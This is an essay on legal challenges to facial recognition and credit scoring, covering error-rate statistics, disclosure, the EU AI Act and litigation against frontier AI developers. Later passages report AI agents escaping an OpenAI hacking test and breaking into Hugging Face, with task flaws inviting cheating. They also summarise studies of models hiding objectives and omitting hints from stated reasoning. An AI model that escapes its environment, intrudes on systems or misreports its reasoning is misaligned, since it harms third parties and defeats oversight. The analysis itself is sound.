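The Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people after deployments of facial recognition cameras between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The cameras scanned more than three million faces, or at least 3,100 for each arrest. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed cameras mounted on lampposts and similar fixtures, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live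 facial recognition use* (2026).

These totals include people whom the same officers would have caught without the cameras. To find out what the cameras add, a force could pick 40 shifts and toss a coin to decide which ones get cameras, keeping the number of officers the same. If the camera shifts led to 60 arrests of wanted people and the ordinary shifts led to 45, the cameras contributed 15 arrests. A court should count only those 15 on the government's side of the fair balance.

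A low error rate can't replace this comparison, because a system can rarely misidentify people and still lead to no arrests. British Transport Police scanned more than half a million faces in a London trial, with one false positive and no arrests, according to Carter (2026) in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*. At Croydon's arrest rate, they would have made over 180 arrests.

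The baseline depends on the aim. Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments in Essex. That would be a serious problem for a force that justified its cameras as a way to reduce crime. It matters less in London, where the written policy says the purpose is to locate people. A force shouldn't be able to switch between the two aims depending on which figures look better.

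### The price of a milder setting

The best public evidence on milder settings comes from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). For this study, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, the software that the London and South Wales police forces use. In the summer of 2022, about 400 volunteers, most of them from agencies for film and television extras, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory later compared the footage with a list of about 178,000 police photographs. No police force had used a list nearly that long, but a realistic one would have produced too few errors to study.

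| Similarity threshold | Recognised when on the watchlist | False matches in 4,000 passes by people not on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 46 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 19 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 10 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 |

This is nearly the evidence that the less intrusive means stage needs. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 makes the software miss six more wanted people in every hundred and removes all ten false matches. A judge can then decide whether missing those six people would "unacceptably" compromise the aim. The Metropolitan Police moved to 0.64 in July 2024, so they presumably thought the loss acceptable. Another force that uses the same software at 0.60 should have to explain why it needs the extra matches more than the Metropolitan Police do.

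A shorter watchlist also reduces false matches, and according to Mansfield the software recognises the people who remain on it about as often as before. The only drawback is that the software can no longer find the people the police removed, and past alerts would show how many arrests came from those entries.

There are no field results from London for a short watchlist. In the 130 deployments that the Equality and Human Rights Commission's statistician analysed for Holgate and Farbey, the smallest watchlist had 13,419 names. The cameras identified at most 0.16 per cent of the people listed in any deployment, and on the worst day they identified none. With rates that low, it would be reasonable to ask whether a tenth of the names accounted for most of the arrests.

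### How many false alerts in Croydon?

At the fair balance stage a court needs to know how many people the system wrongly flags. The police could simply produce their count for Croydon. But a claimant who had to estimate it from the accuracy figures in the London judgment and the press would get very different answers:

| Rate | False alerts among 470,000 people |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, threshold 0.60, 10,000 names (0.017%) | 80 |
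| Laboratory, threshold 0.60, 1,000 names (0.002%) | 9 |
| London streets, 1 January to 10 September 2024 (1 in 33,435) | 14 |
| London streets, September 2024 to September 2025 (about 1 in 300,000) | 1 or 2 |

None of the laboratory rates in the judgment matches how London uses the system. Watchlists averaged 15,537 names, which would raise the first estimate from 80 to about 123 at the old threshold of 0.60. The force now uses a higher threshold, which lowers the estimate. The 2024 street rate is also out of date, because the force used 0.60 for most of that period.

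The laboratory found no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, although the London judgment gives the laboratory's rates only for 0.60. But the result at 0.64 offers limited reassurance. If the true rate were 3 in 4,000, a test of 4,000 passes would still find no false matches about one time in twenty. Scaled down from the test's 178,000 photographs to the 15,537 used in Croydon, that rate would give about 31 false alerts. The 4,000 passes also came from only about 400 people, who each walked by several times, and false matches tend to cluster: both of those found at 0.62 came from the same person. If we count people instead of passes, the test cannot rule out about 300 false alerts in Croydon.

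The street figures are much better evidence of the current error rate than the laboratory test, because they cover millions of faces. But the police can count a false alert only if they recognise it as false. Mansfield discarded every match between a member of the public and a police photograph, because there was no way to know which were correct. On the street, an officer can find out by stopping the person, but if officers lose the person in the crowd, they have only the two pictures to compare. The true number of false alerts may therefore be somewhat higher than the recorded one.

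Police guidance is less demanding than any of these figures. It suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most situations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In Croydon, that rate would have allowed up to 470 false alerts, nearly three for every arrest. A court should not accept compliance with the guidance as proof of a fair balance.

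### What small numbers can prove

Holgate and Farbey recorded 453 alerts between 11 September and 31 December 2024, none of them false. This limits how high the false alert rate is likely to have been, though it doesn't prove that the software had stopped making mistakes. If a share *p* of all alerts is false, the chance of seeing none in 453 is (1 − *p*)⁴⁵³, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.66 per cent. A court can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 alert in 150 was false under the conditions of those months. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of clean results.

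The estimate held up well. South East Londoner reported that 0.56 per cent of the force's alerts in 2025 were false, compared with 87.5 per cent in 2020. So a few hundred results can be enough to settle a question about alerts, but not one about pedestrians. By the same shortcut, a tester would need about 900,000 passes without an error to show that the software wrongly flags fewer than 1 passer-by in 300,000.

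Racial bias is harder to assess. Of the ten people whom the cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, eight were Black. The force told the BBC that the sample was very small and that no imbalance was "statistically significant". Whether that is right depends on the racial mix of the people who walked past the cameras. About 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census. If everyone had run the same risk of being wrongly flagged and the crowds had looked like London as a whole, eight or more of the ten would have been Black only about four times in a million. If half the people in the crowds had been Black, it would have happened about one time in eighteen, which is unremarkable.

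By the usual 5 per cent standard, the imbalance is significant unless at least 44 per cent of the people scanned were Black. The police put cameras in areas with large Black communities, so the share was probably above the London average, but 44 per cent would be very high across a whole year. The force should have to tell a court which crowd it compared the eight with. Ten cases are enough to show a large difference if the proportion of Black people among those scanned is known.

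Counts of false matches among passers-by, broken down by race, are not enough to show the cause of a disparity. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more chances of resembling somebody on it, even if the software handles all faces equally well. The laboratory test removed this possibility by using a watchlist with equal numbers of photographs of Asian, Black and White people. At a threshold of 0.56, the software still wrongly matched 22 Black volunteers, 8 Asian and 3 White, although White volunteers made nearly half of the passes by the camera.

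The laboratory found no statistically significant difference at settings of 0.60 and above, and this is the finding the police presented in court. But there were hardly any errors to compare at those settings. One of the laboratory's criteria also counted a system as fair if the difference between groups was not significant, which makes a smaller test easier to pass. Mansfield himself warned that if the settings allow more false alerts, these will probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people. Together with the eight in ten figure, the laboratory results make it likely that the software is partly responsible for the disparity.

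At the fair balance stage, the court would need to know the cause of a wrongful stop mainly to decide what the police should change, because the person stopped is no better off if the fault lies in the watchlist.

### Which mistakes do officers catch?

Authorities usually answer evidence of errors by pointing out that a person checks every result. Neither of the laboratory's tests of live systems included the people who do this checking. The only London figures come from police use on the streets. Between January and 10 October 2025 there were 12 false alerts, and in four of them the police had no contact with the person. Officers therefore caught at most a third of the mistakes before approaching anyone, and fewer if they simply lost sight of the person in some of those four cases.

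The consequences seem to have been mostly mild. The force says officers spoke to the others in the first ten cases for less than five minutes and arrested none of them. Shaun Thompson's stop lasted much longer. A court weighing the harm should look at the worst stops as well as the typical ones, because a pedestrian could face either.

Officers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct alert. A force could measure both mistakes by adding test alerts with known answers to an ordinary shift. Measuring them matters more for systems with more errors, such as the tool that British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that in limited circumstances this tool was more likely to wrongly include some demographic groups in its results. It also says that trained users and investigators must check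 every potential match, and that these safeguards reduce the risk to innocent people.

That may well be true, but telling people to check does not show how well they check. The police commissioners' association said that the lack of any known harm was "more by luck than design", according to DIGIT. The data protection regulator complained that nobody had told it about the problem. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter. If the inspectors test the human checkers, courts would have figures for a safeguard they have so far mostly taken on trust.

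### Where tests from outside go wrong

Essex Police use facial recognition from another company, Corsight. When the National Physical Laboratory replayed its 2022 footage through Corsight's software, it recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers on the watchlist. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras due to* reported that when Cambridge researchers tested the system with nearly 200 people during a real deployment in Essex, it recognised only about half. The camera position, the light, the settings or the software version could each explain part of the gap. The 89 per cent figure is accurate for the laboratory's test, but an authority that quoted it in court would mislead the judge about how well the system worked in Essex.

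In both tests, the system was best at recognising Black men who were on the watchlist, but only the Cambridge researchers found the difference statistically significant, according to Essex Police (2026). Unlike in London, the people affected are ones the police are looking for. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Computer Weekly that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if he was Black. These men are correctly identified, but as a group they can complain of unequal enforcement, which a court would not detect from false positive rates alone.

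*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* (Wilding and Booth) reports that the force stopped using the cameras after the Cambridge study. The force now believes that an updated algorithm has fixed the problem. If the update changed how the software scores faces, the Cambridge figures no longer describe the system in use, and neither the force nor its critics can rely on them to show whether it works. Any test result that reaches a court should include the software version, the threshold and the kind of place where the test was run, and the authority should have to say what has changed since.

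The evidence on rare failures is also weak. Mansfield's volunteers included one pair of identical twins, whose still photographs scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above the threshold for an alert. The software never confused them in the live test, but both were on the watchlist, so it always had the correct face to match. If only one had been listed, the other might well have triggered an alert. Shaun Thompson was in that position, because his brother was on the watchlist and he was not. A pair of non-identical twins, who are genetically no closer than other siblings, scored about as low against each other as strangers do, but one pair is too few to show that the software can reliably tell siblings apart.

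### What access to the inside adds

An auditor with "black-box" access can only feed in cases and record the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors often need more. With "white-box" access, an auditor can also examine and alter the system's learned numbers and trace how an input passes through them. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

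Even limited access to the inside of a face recognition system helps a lot. The laboratory had the similarity scores as well as the alerts. At a threshold of 0.64 there were no false matches to count, but the scores just below it showed whose faces came closest to one. With the learned numbers, an expert could search directly for pairs of faces that the software wrongly matches, instead of waiting for similar-looking people, such as brothers, to pass the camera. The expert could also look for cases where an updated version and the old one give different results.

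In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data succeeded. The fourth could only put questions to the model, and it failed. Four teams is a small sample, and the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the data may have helped them more than the weights did. That would help courts, because lawyers can understand a list of training data more easily than a model's weights. Outside testing is also limited because general-purpose models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

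Explanations offered in place of this access also need testing. One popular kind, the saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the output of an image-recognition network. Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced the learned numbers in such networks with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same highlights, so they could hardly have been showing what the networks had learned.

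Language models that write out their reasoning have a similar weakness, since fluent reasoning can leave out what changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, but an authority that offers a model's reasoning as the reasons for its decision should show that someone has checked it.

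To check an explanation, the tester simply changes entries one at a time, as with Anna's credit score, including some that the explanation left out. An untested explanation adds little to the authority's own assurance, but one that stays consistent with the results of many such changes is useful evidence. It might show, for instance, that software is reacting to the background of a photograph.

### Getting the evidence into court

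Much of the evidence on London's cameras is already written down. The policy requires a written application for each deployment, with assessments of its effect on the community, equality and data protection. Officers must also keep logs of how they planned and carried out the deployment. Since Holgate and Farbey saw only a blank form, a claimant who argues proportionality should ask for the completed forms and logs from a sample of deployments chosen by the court rather than the police.

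English judges can order disclosure in judicial review, and public authorities have a duty to be candid about how they made their decisions. Judges can also ask for information without ordering it. Most of the street accuracy figures in the London judgment come from a note that the court requested from one of the police's barristers. The judges called the note helpful and nobody disputed it, but this is an odd way to establish an error rate, because the figures came from the side that benefits from a low one and no statistician had to answer questions about them.

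A court-appointed expert would be better in these disputes. English judges can direct both sides to use a single expert, and the Vienna court appointed one in the credit-scoring case. The rule that kept Martin Utley's reports out of the London case could also exclude this evidence, so a claimant has to plead an argument that makes it relevant. If the instructions ask how many wanted people the police would have missed with half the watchlist, the judge can use the answer at the less intrusive means stage. Asking whether the system is accurate would only produce a percentage. If the software is a trade secret, the expert can inspect it in confidence.

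When evidence is missing, courts should ask why. If an authority has test results and refuses to produce them, the judge can infer that they are unfavourable, much as the Strasbourg court drew conclusions from Russia's silence about facial recognition in the Moscow underground. If the authority never ran a test, the judge can't draw that inference, but the authority still has the burden of justification and may fail to discharge it. Deletion is harder to deal with, because a court that punished police for erasing the data of people who don't match would encourage forces to keep everyone's facial data. The court should ask for a test with volunteers instead. With watchlists, however, a force could delete the names and photographs and still keep a count of how many people were listed for each kind of offence.

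EU law goes further for defective products. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers software, but it applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and only to harms such as injury, property damage and loss of data. Someone the police wrongly stop would rarely qualify. The European Commission proposed disclosure rules for a wider range of harm from AI systems but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

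### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act should eventually supply a good deal of this evidence. For "high-risk" systems, which include many that police forces, welfare offices and lenders use, developers will have to write technical documentation that covers the system's expected accuracy, including for the specific groups of people on whom it will be used. This accuracy information is relevant to fair balance. For systems that identify people at a distance, automatic logs must record when each use took place, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who checked the result. A court could use these logs to check, for example, whether the same two officers approved every alert within seconds.

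A court would learn little from the logs about whom the system missed, because they need only record inputs that led to a match. Public bodies and lenders must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system, including who may suffer harm and how people will supervise the system. The Act does not require this assessment to compare the system with milder alternatives, so an authority could complete it without producing any evidence for the less intrusive means stage.

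Hardly any of this is binding yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. National Law Review reported that the new date for stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement and credit assessment is 2 December 2027. If a claimant asks a German lender for its AI Act documentation in December 2026, the lender may correctly reply that it doesn't need to have any. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images and wouldn't help this claimant.

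Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This makes evidence of bias easier to collect, so an organisation will now find it harder to argue that data protection law prevented it from measuring errors by ethnicity.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Where national law allows such a use, a judge or an independent authority must normally approve it in advance, based on "objective evidence or clear indications" that it is necessary and proportionate. Police in the EU should therefore have to present their evidence before they deploy the cameras. The Act does not bind police in Britain, where the London force authorises its own deployments.

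For most other systems, claimants in the EU must still rely on data protection law. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and the assessment must address whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. This makes it a better source on alternatives than the assessment required by the AI Act. The separate EU rules for police data also require impact assessments and logs, but an assessment need only cover the risks to people and the safeguards against them. A police force can therefore comply without recording why a less intrusive method would not have worked.

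## Have judgments changed the systems?

Losing a case can make an authority stop using a system, rewrite the rules for using it, or change the model. In the Dutch, British and German cases, new rules have been the most common result. SyRI is the only one of these systems that a judgment clearly stopped. No court ordered anyone to change a model, although Schufa replaced its scoring method during years of litigation.

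### The Dutch state gave up SyRI and kept linking data

The Dutch state did not appeal, so it never resumed using SyRI. The government gave up little, since it had rarely used the system and the judgment did not remove the agencies' broader power to exchange data.

In June 2024, the Dutch Senate passed the bill on data processing by partnerships, which Appelman and colleagues had considered arguably more invasive than SyRI. The act gives four existing partnerships a legal basis for pooling personal data, mainly to fight financial and organised crime. Like SyRI, it lets several agencies combine their files on the same person, but benefit fraud isn't its main target.

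The ruling did not make the risk models public either. The public learned more from journalists than from the lawsuit about what Dutch officials treated as suspicious.

### South Wales carried on under new rules

After South Wales Police lost the *Bridges* appeal in 2020, it rewrote its policy and resumed using facial recognition cameras. When the Information Commissioner's Office published its audit of the South Wales and Gwent forces (ICO 2025), both were using facial recognition, including live cameras.

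The software seems to have become much more accurate. Computer Weekly quoted a police statement that there had been no false alerts in South Wales "for several years", compared with 208 in the year to June 2018. But the judgment can't have done much to improve the model, because the supplier had already introduced a better algorithm during the trial, before any court ruled.

The judgment may also have helped by prompting tests of the software. The Court of Appeal had criticised South Wales Police for never properly checking its software for bias, and every police force in England and Wales has the same equality duty. South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software, according to the Metropolitan Police website. The tests showed how many false matches a higher similarity threshold would prevent, and the Metropolitan Police has since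 raised its threshold. If the judgment prompted the tests, it indirectly spared some people a wrongful stop. The order of events fits that link but doesn't prove it.

By contrast, the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which sets out the reasons for new legislation, cites *Bridges* as a ruling that police have a legal basis for using facial recognition. That is correct, although the police force lost the case. In the same paragraph, the Home Office worries that the existing patchwork of rules may not give police "sufficient confidence to use the technology at greater scale". It therefore wants clearer rules partly so that police can use facial recognition more.

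### London before and after the judgment

The best evidence that lawsuits can achieve something without a judgment comes from London. The Metropolitan Police replaced its policy in September 2024, about four months after Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo sued, and paid Thompson a settlement. The claim also revealed information that was otherwise hard for the public to get, such as the laboratory error rates and the police's own estimate of how much of London the cameras could cover.

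The force had also raised its similarity threshold in July 2024, two months after the claim, which changed how the system behaved without changing the model. The change may have had nothing to do with Thompson, since the laboratory had published its results the year before. The force might also have revised its policy anyway, because it has since said that its policy documents are subject to annual review. Still, the timing suggests that the claim mattered.

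The claimants then lost. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the ruling "a significant and important victory for public safety" (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). Two months later, in June 2026, the force said it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December. They would go on lampposts and similar street furniture (Police Professional, *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*, 2026). Permanent cameras on Oxford Street are due to start scanning passers-by that month (Crow's Nest, *Met Police deploys live facial recognition*, 2026). Rowley described the rollout as the most significant expansion since the technology came to London (Local Government Lawyer, *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*). Big Brother Watch's *Fixed facial recognition cameras to be installed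 in West End* (2026) reported plans for six more areas in the coming year.

Both trade publications presented the expansion as following the Croydon pilot and the court ruling. But the judges had not ruled on permanent cameras or on proportionality, so the ruling is weak support for scanning everyone who shops on Oxford Street.

The judgment probably didn't cause the expansion either. The Croydon pilot began in October 2025, three months before the hearing, so the force was already moving towards fixed cameras. Winning the case removed a legal risk for the force. A defeat might have delayed the expansion, or the force might have rewritten its policy again and gone ahead, as South Wales Police did.

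Fixed cameras could also strengthen a future claim. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal refused to add up negligible effects on thousands of different people, but it did not have to consider repeated scans of the same person. A shop assistant who passes a camera twice a day on 225 working days would be scanned 450 times a year if the camera were always on. A court could add up those scans without departing from *Bridges*, because they all affect one person.

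### Audits and pauses

The London judicial review delayed the Information Commissioner's proposed audit of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition. The audit came out on 20 November 2026, seven months after the judgment, with 29 recommendations. The delay mattered because an auditor can examine how officers follow a policy in practice, which the High Court mostly declined to do.

Police forces tend to accept such advice. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, reported that the regulator made 107 recommendations across five audited forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. But a force that accepts only part of a recommendation can leave out the difficult changes, and outsiders may not notice because the regulator publishes less than a court does. Computer Weekly pointed out that the summary of the South Wales and Gwent audit gave each recommendation's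 priority but no specifics.

The clearest recent halt in Britain, by Essex Police, happened without a judgment or an audit. The force paused its live facial recognition cameras before the auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* suggested that the new test reports could lead to a relaunch. Testing led to a pause and a change of software, and the High Court was not asked to order either in London.

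### The law the British government has promised

On 4 November 2026 the government said it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to enforce standards. Under the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technologies would have to undergo rigorous independent testing for age, gender or race bias. In extreme cases the independent body could seek an injunction to stop a force from using them.

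That last power could solve several problems that claimants have had in court. A watchdog with staff and access to police records could bring better evidence than a campaign group, and it would not need to find a person whom the software had wrongly matched. Judges would still decide the case, but one of the parties would be an expert public body.

The law would also require facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate", so that police use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. This responds to a gap that the Court of Appeal noticed in *Bridges*. But wanted people *could* be in central London at any time, so a rule that used that word would exclude very little there.

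It is also hard to reconcile with a use that the same announcement praises. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching court orders or registration requirements. The other 79 were not arrested for a breach, and people on the register are not necessarily wanted for anything. Either the law will allow more than the announcement suggests, or police will have to give up some of these checks.

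None of this is law yet. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like, which rules would be in the statute rather than a code of practice, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

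Police are expanding their use of facial recognition before rules for it are in place. The government has already spent £11 million on tripling the number of facial recognition vans, and Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported critics' complaint that police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. By the time Parliament votes, forces will have bought equipment and come to depend on it, which will make strict limits harder to pass.

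Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry on 25 November that will examine whether new police technologies are delivering the intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026). Courts have mostly avoided this question. The committee could start with the Home Office's statement that crime fell by 10.5 per cent in Croydon compared with the year before the pilot. The statement includes no figures for similar places without cameras.

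### Schufa's simpler score

Schufa made the biggest deliberate change to a model. Its old method used more than 250 criteria to calculate six scores for different industries, according to Blasek. The new one uses 12, and people can see for free how much each affects their score. It no longer considers age or address. Schufa has said it avoids complex artificial intelligence models because they would be harder to explain.

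The courts had never told Schufa to use fewer criteria. But a company that has to explain its scores to customers has a good reason to choose a method it can explain. A duty to give explanations can therefore change a model even if no judge examines it.

It is unclear whether this happened at Schufa. The company dates its transparency campaign to 2022, before the CJEU ruled in *OQ*, and traces the idea to a 2018 report by a government advisory council on consumer affairs. The lawsuit could still have been a cause, because OQ's case had reached the CJEU in 2021 and Schufa could see the risk of losing well before the ruling.

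The new score is easier to understand, but customers still can't tell whether it is right. Blasek wondered why opening three accounts or credit cards apparently earns 82 points over one period and none over another. If Schufa can only point to its statistics, she suggested, customers may have exchanged one black box for another. She also worried that the score could discourage people from switching banks to get a better deal. Removing age from the score doesn't necessarily remove its influence, because if a long credit history earns points, young people will still tend to do worse.

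The change also creates an unusually good test of whether less intrusive means would work as well. Schufa has the data to calculate both the old and new scores for the same past borrowers and compare how well each predicted who repaid, and a regulator could ask for the result. If 12 criteria predict repayment about as well as 250, Schufa did not need most of the data in its old score. If they predict it much worse, lenders will refuse more people who would have repaid, or lend to more who won't.

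German legislators have been slower than the company. In February 2024 the government proposed adding section 37a to the data protection act. It would have given people a right to know the data behind their score, the weights of the most influential criteria and how meaningful the score is. The bill lapsed with that parliament. New scoring rules were due to take effect on 20 November 2026. A right to know how meaningful a score is would matter most, because the Federal Court of Justice found no such right in the GDPR.

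### Would this have happened without the lawsuits?

The promised legislation cannot be credited to the courts alone, because regulators and campaigners were pressing for change at the same time as the claimants. The ICO investigated police facial recognition and published its findings in October 2019, ten months before the *Bridges* appeal judgment (ICO, 2019). In February 2026 the regulator called for stricter proportionality tests, according to MLex's *UK police facial-recognition use needs tighter rules, privacy watchdog says* (2026). In its assessment, the Home Office mentions judicial reviews among the pressures on it, alongside many letters from the public, campaign groups and members of parliament. A former policing minister had also held meetings at which police, companies and civil society groups agreed that a clearer law would help.

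Litigation can make a system easier to defend in court, which is a stronger objection than that it changes too little. In London, the police adopted a more detailed policy after the first claim, and the High Court then upheld it largely because it was detailed. The claimants had in effect helped the police write rules that could survive a challenge. Under those rules, the force can now use the cameras much more widely than it did when Thompson was stopped, and with less legal risk.

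But the detail also makes it easier to challenge a camera's location. Before September 2024, someone who objected to a location had to argue about how much discretion the law allows. The policy now defines which areas count as crime hotspots and sets how far from them a camera may stand. A claimant could use a map and the police's own crime figures to prove that officers had put a camera somewhere the policy doesn't allow.

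## Could litigation constrain frontier models?

Unlike a police camera system or a credit score, which does one job, a frontier model does thousands for anyone who pays for it. Its developer is a private company, usually American. Proportionality binds public bodies, so a European court can apply it directly when a state uses such a model on people. Claimants who want to constrain the developer have to rely on the state's duty to protect people, on regulators, or on the ordinary law of negligence and consumer protection.

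### When the state is the user

Suppose a welfare office has a frontier model read claimants' files and suggest whom to investigate. This interferes with private life much as the Dutch agencies' use of SyRI did, and a court can apply all four stages of the test to it, even if another company built the model. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that a police force could not leave checking for bias to the supplier, and a welfare office in England has the same equality duty.

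Such a claim could well succeed. The office would have to show what the model adds to ordinary checks, and a short list of readable rules might work just as well as the model. A general-purpose model also processes everything in the file, so the office would find it hard to prove that a claimant's health or religion had no influence on the result.

If a court ordered a government office to stop using a model, the order would bind only that office. The developer would lose one customer but could still sell the same model to everyone else. Government contracts do give the state some leverage, because an office that expects to defend a system in court has a reason to demand test results before it signs. That may improve how developers test and document their models, but it's unlikely to affect which models they train.

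### What the climate cases offer

Human rights law also requires states to protect people from harm by private parties, and climate campaigners have had the most success with this argument. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. It based this duty on the rights to life and to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government objected that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world's, and the judges replied that every country must do its share.

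The Strasbourg court went less far in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women and four of its members. It found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 because its climate rules had serious gaps, including the lack of a carbon budget or any similar limit on national emissions. The state kept a wide margin of appreciation over how to cut emissions, but a much narrower one over whether to set adequate targets. The association could sue, but the four women could not, because climate change had not affected them severely enough. The association only had to show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm to its members, not that they would have prevented it.

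People worried about AI could use both points. An association could sue on behalf of everyone who depends on hospital computers, for example, and argue that the state does not adequately regulate companies whose models can break into those computers.

The comparison with climate litigation fails on measurement. A tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect wherever it is released, governments count the tonnes every year, and scientists can estimate how many more would exceed a temperature limit. The 25 per cent cut ordered in *Urgenda* came from a range that the UN's climate panel had published and governments had repeatedly endorsed. AI risk has no such unit. The amount of computation used in training is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is or how well the company contains it. Nobody could tell whether a state had complied with a court order to reduce AI risk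 by 25 per cent.

Causation is also harder to prove. The Dutch government accepted the climate science, so the judges could concentrate on what the state had to do about it. Experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, and a government sued over that risk would call the more sceptical experts as witnesses.

I think an older case would serve claimants better. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), an expert report had warned the authorities that methane could explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul. They took no effective action, and two years later an explosion killed 39 people. The Strasbourg court found a violation of the right to life. The court didn't need a global measure of the risk from rubbish tips, because the authorities knew about a specific danger and could have had the gas vented. Likewise, a claim about AI would be strongest if an incident had already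 shown which safeguard failed and the state still hadn't required companies to have it. But the claim would be narrow, and an EU member state could answer that it already has the AI Act.

### From the state to the company

Dutch campaigners have tried to extend the same reasoning from the state to a private company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, to 45 per cent below 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty of care to limit its emissions and that human rights help to define this duty, although the Convention binds only states. But it could not find a percentage that applied to Shell in particular. It also reasoned that Shell could comply with the order on fuel by ceasing to resell it, and that other companies would then sell it instead.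 The campaigners took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

An AI developer would argue both that no science determines how fast one company may safely develop its models and that, if a court slowed it down, its customers could go to a rival. The argument about rivals is a good answer to a claim that one developer should build less capable models, but a poor answer to a claim that a developer should keep its experiments from breaking into other people's computers, because those break-ins would not simply move to a rival.

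### California v OpenAI

That second kind of claim is now before a court. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when run as AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Hundreds of these agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

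California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares.

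Neither law mentions proportionality, but under one test California courts use for "unfair" practices, the judge weighs a practice's usefulness against the harm it does. This is close to the fair balance stage of a proportionality test, and here it would apply to a private company.

The other stages of the proportionality test would also make sense here. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tells each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Its aim is clear and legitimate, since a developer ought to know what its models can do. Its suitability is less certain. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that ExploitGym's designers estimate about 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. Those tasks could not measure hacking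 skill as intended, and they gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

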